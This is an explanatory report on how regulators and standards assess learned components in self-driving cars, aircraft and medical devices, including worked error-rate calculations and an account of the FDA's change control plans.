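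The last requirement is also demanding, because the listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible and one image can show several signs, but many of the remaining cases would need synthetic images. The team used mathematical models to produce fog and generative AI to produce glare and rain, then checked random samples. The safety argument therefore depends partly on whether the artificial rain resembles real rain closely enough to expose the same mistakes.

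#### The fog test

The developers trained many candidates, starting from a network that had worked in an autonomous truck. They discarded those that failed the mAP requirements, chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, and logged their reasons.

People who had not worked on the network then assembled a separate set of verification images. The set included extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The testers added artificial haze to images to test the effect of fog alone. The chosen network kept its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze perturbation of 0.5.

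Hawkins wanted to show that the network could spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze result doesn't establish this by itself. The 0.5 is the strength setting for the artificial haze, not a visibility in metres, so the carmaker would still have to relate it to real fog and find out how well people see signs in the same conditions. If the car might be driven in denser fog, the developers could improve the network or the vehicle's designers could restrict the car to lighter fog.

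ISO/PAS 8800 requires a carmaker to explain each number and trace it back to a danger, but it supplies none of the figures in the example. Hawkins chose the 95%, 80 metres, 1.2 metres and 0.90, and the 0.5 was a test result. Another carmaker could choose 90% and 60 metres and still conform if it could justify them.

The example resembles AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. Developers using AMLAS work through the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce part of the safety argument at each stage. A carmaker could use it to organise the argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires, though it isn't specific to cars and has no legal force.

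### Who divides the acceptable risk?

The stop-sign example starts from a permitted number of missed signs, but someone else has to set that number. Werling and colleagues, whose paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, see this as a serious gap. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can look away but must take over when the car requests it. BMW's system did this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

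They criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the carmaker has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. The standard relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this division, but neither explains how to do it at Level 3. ISO 21448 recommends the division but only mentions the statistical methods that would make it possible.

The problem is much smaller when a person is driving. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter prevents violent steering and the driver can correct a gentle drift. One failure in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and the carmaker could check that rate on the road. Without an attentive driver, the components that detect and respond to danger have to be far more reliable.

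They illustrate how component failures combine with a car that has three sensors and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If the sensors miss a pedestrian with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and their failures are independent, the car fails to brake with probability

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

With probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, the car would fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. A designer can also use the formula in reverse. If the car may fail once in 100,000 encounters and all three sensors are equally good, each may miss about one pedestrian in 550. The camera team can then use this figure as its target in the ISO/PAS 8800 process.

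However, this target depends on the sensors failing independently. If an unusual situation blinded two of them together once in 10,000 encounters, the car would fail about ten times as often as intended, even if each sensor met its own target. The BMW framework therefore also examines how failures depend on one another and simulates hazardous scenarios to estimate the risk for the whole vehicle.

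Nolte and colleagues agree that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't make this connection, but they think that good systems engineering can. They recommend analysing what the vehicle must do in a situation before considering which part might fail. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars. The designers start from the goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users and find that nobody has specified how the car should treat hidden areas. They then require the car to respond to people it can't yet see, which in turn requires the training data to contain labelled hidden areas.

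This is a convincing way to derive the content of a data set, but it doesn't produce an error rate. The case study leaves out the risk figures, and Nolte and colleagues call for more research on turning measures of vehicle safety into measures for AI components. The BMW criticism therefore still stands as far as the numbers are concerned.

Setting a universal target error rate in ISO/PAS 8800 would probably be a mistake, because a camera needs to be more reliable in a car that has no other sensor than in one that also has radar and lidar. The document's revision is an opportunity to give carmakers a method for calculating the target instead. Until then, an assessor who looks only at the component could approve an excellent argument that it meets a target that is wrong for the car.

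### How well the standards cover known weaknesses

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards, reports and laws with five known weaknesses of neural networks in self-driving cars. The networks may perform badly in unfamiliar scenes, need too much computing power, make decisions that engineers can't explain, produce physically implausible results such as floating pedestrians, or change their output greatly after small changes in the input.

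ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It covers robustness, explainability and performance in unfamiliar scenes, and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the existing documents do not fully cover the five weaknesses.

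The comparison is a useful index of which documents deal with which weaknesses, but it doesn't measure whether following a document would make a carmaker's network safer. The paper also dates ISO/PAS 8800, which was published in 2024, to 2022, so a carmaker should check the details against the documents.

Computing power affects safety, but this is easy to overlook because it seems to be a matter of cost. If a network takes half a second longer on the car's computer than on the developers' machine, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers another seven metres before it can react. Examining the differences between the two computers, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires, should reveal this delay if the team measures time as well as accuracy.

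Attackers can also exploit some of these weaknesses. For example, a sticker might cause a network to miss a vehicle on the road. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore propose doing the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 together with the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard.

### A safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, including self-driving cars. It requires a safety case for the complete product but sets no minimum for how well it must drive. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it names non-determinism and vulnerability to adversarial inputs as problems of neural networks, and requires safety claims to be rigorously justified. The carmaker would have to consider stickers designed to fool the sign detector, and explain why its test results are reliable if the same scene can lead to different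 outputs.

ISO/TS 5083 also covers automated driving systems as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out hazard and risk analysis, which ISO assigns to ISO/TS 5083 and other documents. One annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. ISO published it as a technical specification in 2025, and it is also voluntary.

### The UN rules on automated driving

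The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted for the same requirements under two older agreements with different legal effects. Carmakers in the European Union also have to consider an existing regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

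| Rules | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | Not yet in force; expected at the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 agreement | No mutual recognition; countries use it as a basis for their own rules | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Sets rules for EU type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles | In force; latest consolidated version dated 24 March 2026 |

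Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force because countries have six months to object to the draft. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, and it will become a regulation and enter into force about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date.

The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that will add more detailed requirements to the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is revising its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

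#### What the carmaker must show before approval

The UN rules apply from Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes their central requirement, which is to demonstrate that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The carmaker has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- A safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for keeping the product safe throughout its life. It is subject to audit.
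- Credible tests. The global regulation requires simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of vehicle regulations.
- A safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The carmaker must also be ready to monitor its vehicles in use and report on their safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

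The human driver in the central requirement is a general concept, not a measured benchmark. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, carmakers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no method is presumed better than another. One company might use a mathematical model of human reactions and another crash statistics. This flexibility makes sense while experts disagree about the best method, but it could lead authorities to approve systems that meet quite different standards. The forum had a version of the guidance on its agenda for November 2026.

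#### Learned components under neutral rules

Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle safety researcher, describes the UN rules as technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The rules therefore set no separate pass mark for a learned sign detector. The carmaker has to include evidence about the detector in its safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides one way to organise that evidence.

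The approval authority then has to judge the carmaker's evidence, which may be difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles in 2025 because authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop machine-learning components. The group was due to report its first results by June 2026 and was still considering proposals in October.

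One of those proposals, from the Netherlands, would require a management system specifically for AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, authorities would look at how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors results. Carmakers would not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for every model update. Auditors would have clearer questions to ask, but a company with excellent procedures could still choose a poor target, so somebody would have to examine the evidence for the detector itself.

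The text of Regulation No. 185 also needs work. A British paper submitted for the October 2026 drafting meeting identified some requirements that had no matching assessment provisions and some assessment provisions that had no matching requirements. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, a carmaker might know what to achieve but not how the authority will check it. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments and has until January 2029 to submit the final proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan wants the group to consider systems in which one model does the whole driving task. Such a system may have no separate sign detector to which a carmaker could assign an error rate.

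Many learned components fall outside these rules because they assist a human driver. A separate UN regulation covers systems that help with steering and speed over longer periods, and according to EUR-Lex the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. Regulation No. 185 doesn't require a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an ordinary car's emergency braking system, though a pedestrian it misses may be hurt just as badly.

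## What do aviation authorities ask before a learned component may fly?

Aviation authorities ask for much of the evidence described in the car industry's guidance, such as representative data and independent tests, but they are stricter about where a maker may use a learned component. They are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm, and they agree with each maker on the evidence needed for each project. Neither the European Union nor the United States has binding rules written specifically for such components, and the aviation industry's standard is still a draft.

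### Failure rates for hardware, discipline for software

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a camera system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when one is near. Before anyone builds such a system, safety engineers classify the effect of each possible failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect.

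The class determines how rare the failure must be, and engineers call this limit a quantitative safety objective. A minor failure, which might slightly increase the crew's workload, may happen once in 1,000 flight hours on average. For a catastrophic failure of a large airliner, the usual limit is once in a billion flight hours. Losing the sign warning counts as minor, because the pilot should be looking out for signs anyway.

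Engineers divide this limit among the hardware parts but not the software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, controls how developers work and, by design, avoids failure probabilities. Software is assigned a development assurance level based on how severe its failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). At higher levels, developers must do more to find and correct their mistakes, and much of that work is tracing code back to requirements.

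A trained network breaks this chain, as it does under ISO 26262. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the detailed requirements of a learned component are the learned algorithm itself. The maker therefore can't use the software method unchanged, and the numerical method was meant only for hardware.

### How much authority the machine has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA sorts applications by how much authority they give to the machine. For a taxiing system, the levels might look like this:

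| Level | Division of authority | Possible taxiing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system improves what the human perceives | Highlights signs on a cockpit display |
| 1B | The system helps the human choose an action | Recommends that the pilot stop |
| 2A | The system cooperates and can act, but the human can always override it | Brakes if the pilot doesn't react |
| 2B | The system and the human collaborate, still under the human's oversight | Works out a taxi route with the pilot and adjusts it on the way |
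| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a human safeguards it | Taxis the aircraft while somebody monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Taxis with nobody watching |

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision.

These levels are separate from the assurance levels. A display at Level 1A could still be dangerous if pilots relied on it to land in fog. EASA uses both scales to decide how much of its guidance applies.

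### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces tracing code with what it calls "learning assurance". The maker must show that its engineers found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component works well enough on new inputs and in difficult conditions. Engineers usually draw product development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

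Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the main objectives. Applied to the sign detector, they lead to roughly these steps:

1. Define the operational design domain. The maker lists the airports, weather and lighting in which the detector must work.
2. Manage the data. Engineers collect and label images, check that they are accurate and cover the domain, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
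3. Train the model. They choose performance measures and record the data, software and settings, so that an auditor can work out how they produced a particular version. If the maker wants credit for the training process itself, it must also qualify the training tools.
4. Verify the trained model. Engineers test it on independent images, including ones with noise or bad weather, and calculate a bound on how much worse it might perform on images it has never seen.
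5. Convert the model for the aircraft. The conversion might round off the weights to suit a smaller computer, for example, so the maker must show that it doesn't make the detector worse.
6. Verify the deployed model on the hardware that will fly. If the maker later changes that hardware, it has to work out which of the earlier evidence still holds.

The fourth step is the hardest to satisfy. EASA wants a measurable bound, but in 2024 it still had no agreed way for manufacturers to meet some objectives at the highest criticality levels.

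EASA also requires explainability, which means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, such as a heat map of the pixels that led to a detection. A pilot who has three seconds to react needs something simpler, perhaps the detected sign's position on a display. The system must record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

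EASA accepts that a maker may not be able to explain a network fully, but then requires the maker to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. This is sensible, because a convincing heat map doesn't show that the network will find the next sign.

### What the 2024 guidance leaves out

The concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2 and concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. EASA will initially reject learned components that contain anything at assurance level A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA postponed Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

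EASA doesn't let a maker give one part inside a learned component a lower assurance level because another part would catch its failure. Makers can sometimes do this in conventional designs to reduce the assurance work, but EASA wants more experience with learned components before allowing it there.

The paper isn't binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements that a particular design must meet to be certified.

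### The rules that should follow

The EU's AI Act treats aircraft differently from most other products. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which should support the domains named in Article 108 first and could later extend to others.

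EASA's consultation lasted three months. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. A maker would need that second proposal to know what the specifications mean for a particular product.

In September 2026 EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. In its account of recent work, EASA didn't mention the second proposal or give a date for a binding text. A company designing a sign detector in December 2026 therefore has to work from the concept paper and its discussions with EASA, and accept that the final rules may differ.

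### An industry standard that keeps slipping

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C, so a maker can prepare largely the same software evidence for both. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are trying to produce an equivalent for machine learning, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee has worked on the subject since 2019.

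*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers aircraft with and without crew, as well as air traffic systems. It allows only models that are trained beforehand with supervised learning and do not change in service. It excludes information security, human factors and airborne functions above level C.

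The draft is slightly more permissive than EASA for air traffic systems, which use a separate scale of software assurance levels with 1 as the strictest. The draft covers level 2, which EASA's 2024 paper excludes. A supplier could follow the standard for a level 2 system and still find that EASA would not accept it.

The standard has much in common with learning assurance, including the W shape. Both treat the model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as a single unit. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to integrate the hardware and software items before they can confirm that the deployed model matches the trained one, because checking the items separately isn't enough.

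The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to apply to a detector that finds 90% of signs, because it gives some wrong answers by design. "Correct" must therefore mean that the model meets its performance thresholds, and the presentation elsewhere equates safety with performance at thresholds.

SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's project page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027, so even if the committee meets its target, the first users will have to apply the standard without them.

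### The American approach: projects first

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models, because they require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, whatever technology it uses. But it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, so it agrees on the missing methods with each applicant in a document called an issue paper.

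Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function needed only level D assurance. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that set out how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. Being only one part of a larger system did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

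The project shows that the FAA can approve a way of certifying a neural network under current rules. It provides much less evidence about more dangerous functions, because Collins chose this function for its low risk.

The FAA also wants ARP6983/ED-324 to focus more on the finished model and less on the process that produced it. In meetings with industry, it has proposed that makers set requirements for six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data.

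This concern is reasonable, because a company could document every image and training run and still produce a poor detector. But a good test result means little if nobody knows where the test images came from. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, so the two authorities differ more in emphasis than in principle.

EASA and the FAA differ over how to describe AI. EASA has a category for human-AI teaming, while the FAA wants everyone to treat AI as an algorithm or computer. According to the FAA's roadmap, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because personifying it makes it less clear who is responsible for safe operation. The roadmap also leaves out wider social questions, whereas EASA requires an ethics-based assessment. A manufacturer seeking approval from both would probably have to write some documents twice.

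The FAA had no draft aircraft certification policies open for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

### From a safety objective to a test score

According to Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, EASA's 2024 paper doesn't explain how a maker should turn a safety objective into a performance target for a model. Pai proposes a method for doing this and applies it to the sign detector.

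The calculation starts from the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure. Dmitriev and colleagues, who analysed an earlier version of the system in 2024, allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. They halved this figure because they assumed an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight. Pai keeps the result, so the component may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

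The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system needs to detect signs up to 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, then needs another 20 metres to stop. This leaves the detector about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. The design uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.

The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

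P = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.124, P is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin. In tests, the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one.

The maker also needs to know how far the test result might be from the network's true error rate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. It requires

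*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

independent images, where ε is the acceptable difference and δ limits the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The answer is 26,393 images. This is a cautious figure, because the inequality holds for any distribution of data, and less general methods might need fewer images. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

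#### What the numbers assume

Pai assumes that the camera works, that the image processing and data links add no errors, and that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. The analysis covers missed signs and the warning, but leaves out false alarms and the automatic braking. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

The most important assumption is that the images are independent, and it is false. The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, so glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. As in the stop-sign example, a network could meet the per-image requirement and still miss some signs in all 12 images. If it missed one sign in ten this way, its failure rate would be 500 times the limit.

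Pai replies that the formula is for setting requirements, not for verifying them, and that the maker must test the component on realistic, correlated images. The requirements include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole component, so a proper test would show that this network fails. But the 90% figure then can't establish safety by itself, although Pai describes the requirements as meeting the objective "by construction". The maker still has to show that the system rarely misses a whole sign, which requires test data from many separate approaches to signs, not just many images.

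Whether a design meets the limit also depends on the formula used. Dmitriev and colleagues used a rougher approximation, allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required only five detections. Under Pai's formula, that design would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

The method is still a useful advance because the maker must explain how it arrived at the 90% figure, and an assessor can examine each step and challenge the weak ones. It departs from normal practice by putting a software-like error into a calculation meant for random hardware faults. Pai justifies this by arguing that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, but images arrive with certain frequencies, so wrong answers do too.

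### What may not fly yet

Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard provides a way to approve a learned component at level A or B. This rules out, for example, a network whose failure alone could cause a crash on landing. The committee drafting the standard has not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels.

Approval of components that keep learning in flight is further away. The FAA regards such learning as a research topic because an authority can't examine each version of a model that keeps changing. Approval may require new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification.

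EASA has started to look at some of the other gaps. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which covers reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 systems that may have no human present. The comment period closed on 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish a separate report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

The proposed issue would also relax one current restriction, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). EASA could lower the assurance level required of a system by one step if the system made flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument for this is that strict requirements can keep a helpful device out of the cockpit even when its failure would leave the crew no worse off than today. But pilots may watch less closely for signs once they have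 a detector, which could make its failure more dangerous than the original assessment assumed.

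## What do medical-device regulators ask, and how may an approved model be changed?

Medical regulators have much more experience with learned components than aviation authorities do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them in that year, according to PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a company press release. The FDA has no general minimum accuracy for these devices, and its guidance on them isn't binding. The car and aviation rules mostly don't settle how a maker can retrain a model after approval, but the FDA lets the maker describe the change and its tests in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker has to follow it.

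### Getting a device onto the US market

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients. If a feeding tube seems to be in the wrong place, the program moves the image up the radiologist's queue. The maker of such a program could reach the US market in one of three ways:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
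- **De Novo classification.** No suitable predicate exists, but the FDA can control the risk with general rules and special ones for that type of device.
- **Premarket approval.** The maker of a high-risk device has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

If a similar program is already on sale, the maker will probably choose the 510(k) route. The review is largely a comparison with that earlier program, called the predicate, so the result depends partly on how good the predicate was.

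Some software needs no authorisation. In early 2026 the FDA exempted some wellness features and tools that support clinical decisions, MedTech Dive (2026) reported. The X-ray program wouldn't qualify, because the legal exemption for decision support excludes software that analyses medical images.

### What the FDA wants to see

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the guidance covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance, and recommends what to put in a marketing submission. The draft is 67 pages long and deals with user interfaces, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

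The FDA has still not finalized the draft guidance. In fiscal 2026 the draft was on the FDA's B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Until the draft is finalized, the most detailed final text is the FDA's guidance on change plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which also shows what evidence reviewers look for.

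#### Data and correct answers

Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that makers must train their models on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate them in that population. The 2024 guidance separates training data from tuning data, which developers use to choose between candidate models, and from test data, which they must never use in training. The test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. Otherwise a model could score well by relying on patterns specific to one hospital, such as the way its staff position patients.

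The maker also has to explain the reference standard, meaning how it decided the correct answer for each image. If radiologists decided, the FDA wants to know how many there were, how qualified they were and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether their errors might be correlated with the model's. If the same radiologists labelled the training and test images and always overlooked one kind of misplacement, the model could learn to overlook it too and still get a perfect test score.

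#### Subgroups

Makers should consider race, ethnicity, sex, age and disease severity where they matter, and identify high-risk groups that need separate evaluation, because an overall score can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose 900 adults and 100 children each have a misplaced tube, and the X-ray program finds 828 of the tubes in adults and 72 of those in children. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity is 92% for adults and only 72% for children.

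The FDA doesn't give a maximum acceptable gap. The maker has to propose one, or restrict the program to adults.

#### Use and labelling

A test on stored images may not be enough if the risk depends on what people do with the output. The X-ray program doesn't make diagnoses, but a radiologist who trusts it may not read the unflagged images until the afternoon. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers whether testing needs to include people using the device.

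Labelling must include adequate directions for use. If the device has an authorised change plan, the FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and the use of machine learning, and warn that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how well the current version performs and what data the maker used. It should leave out planned changes that users don't have yet, because describing them could mislead users.

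### The standards behind a submission

Several documents help makers organise this evidence:

| Document | Edition | Role | Force in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Third edition, 2019 | Managing a device's risks, before and after sale | Voluntary |
| AAMI/BSI 34971 | 2023 | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Voluntary guidance |
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended in 2015 | Developing and maintaining medical software | Voluntary |
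| Good machine learning practice, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) | January 2025 | Ten guiding principles | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO 13485 | 2016 | Running the company's quality system | Mandatory since 2 February 2026 |

The FDA made the voluntary standard ISO 13485 mandatory by writing it directly into its regulation.

Under ISO 14971, the maker of the X-ray program would identify hazards such as a missed tube, estimate the risk, reduce it and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AAMI/BSI 34971 helps the maker look for causes that ordinary software doesn't have, such as unrepresentative training data or a radiologist trusting the output too much.

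IEC 62304 sorts software into classes A, B and C by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires more documentation for the higher classes. It works well for the code that loads the images and sorts the queue, but it has the same difficulty with a trained network as ISO 26262 has in cars.

The IMDRF's principles include using independent test data, giving users clear information, monitoring models after release, and focusing on how the human and the AI perform together instead of on the model alone. They are sensible, but a maker couldn't use them to decide whether 90% sensitivity is enough.

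### How a change plan works

A manufacturer must generally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily have such an effect, so manufacturers had a reason not to retrain. The FDA suggested change plans in 2019, but the AI devices on the market were still "locked" when it issued its guidance in December 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

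Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA explained in a January 2025 webinar that the law covers all types of device, while the guidance deals only with AI. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It keeps the same basic three-part structure.

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The changes may improve accuracy, add compatible equipment or adapt the device to a group within the original patient population, but they must not change its intended use. The maker also describes how often it expects to update the device and whether all customers will get the same version.

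**The modification protocol** explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

1. Data management: where new images will come from, how experts will label them and how the maker will keep test images away from developers.
2. Retraining: what will trigger it, and which parts of the model may change.
3. Performance evaluation: the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks.
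4. Update procedures: how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them and how it will monitor the results.

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original, and considers the combined effect of all the changes, since two changes that are harmless separately might cause problems together. For example, the X-ray program might work with a new machine and with a faster image format, but not with the compressed images that the new machine produces in that format.

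The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission. If it finds problems that the maker can't resolve, the maker can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

### Retraining the X-ray program for a new machine

In the FDA's example, the maker validated the feeding-tube program for certain X-ray machines and planned to add others. The plan also allowed the maker to retrain the program to raise its sensitivity. The FDA uses letters in place of the figures, but says in a footnote that a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

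The figures below are invented. Suppose the original program finds 90% of misplaced tubes, and the plan allows a loss of no more than three percentage points on a new machine. The maker tests the retrained program on *n* X-rays that show a misplaced tube, and it finds 90% again. The 95% confidence interval then extends roughly

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*)

on either side of that result. With 100 images, the lower end is about 84%, so the test can't rule out an unacceptable loss. The maker needs 385 images to bring the lower end up to 87%.

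Even 385 images aren't really enough. If the new machine makes no difference and the true sensitivity is still 90%, the measured sensitivity will fall below 90% by chance in about half of such tests, and the program will fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the maker needs about 785 images of misplaced tubes. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, the maker would have to collect about 39,000 consecutive X-rays. The maker could select extra images with misplaced tubes instead, but the plan should explain how.

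A complete plan for this change would therefore need several limits:

- the minimum image quality of a compatible machine
- the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity
- the largest acceptable rise in false alarms
- the confidence level and number of images
- separate limits for any high-risk groups

It should also specify which earlier version the program must match. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates that each lost three points could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. To prevent this, the 2024 guidance recommends comparing each update with both the latest version and the original.

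With such a plan, the maker could sort possible changes as follows. The table adapts several of the FDA's examples to the X-ray program.

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrain for a new X-ray machine that meets the plan's specification, and pass every test | No, but the maker documents the change and updates the label |
| Retrain for that machine, but judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol | Yes |
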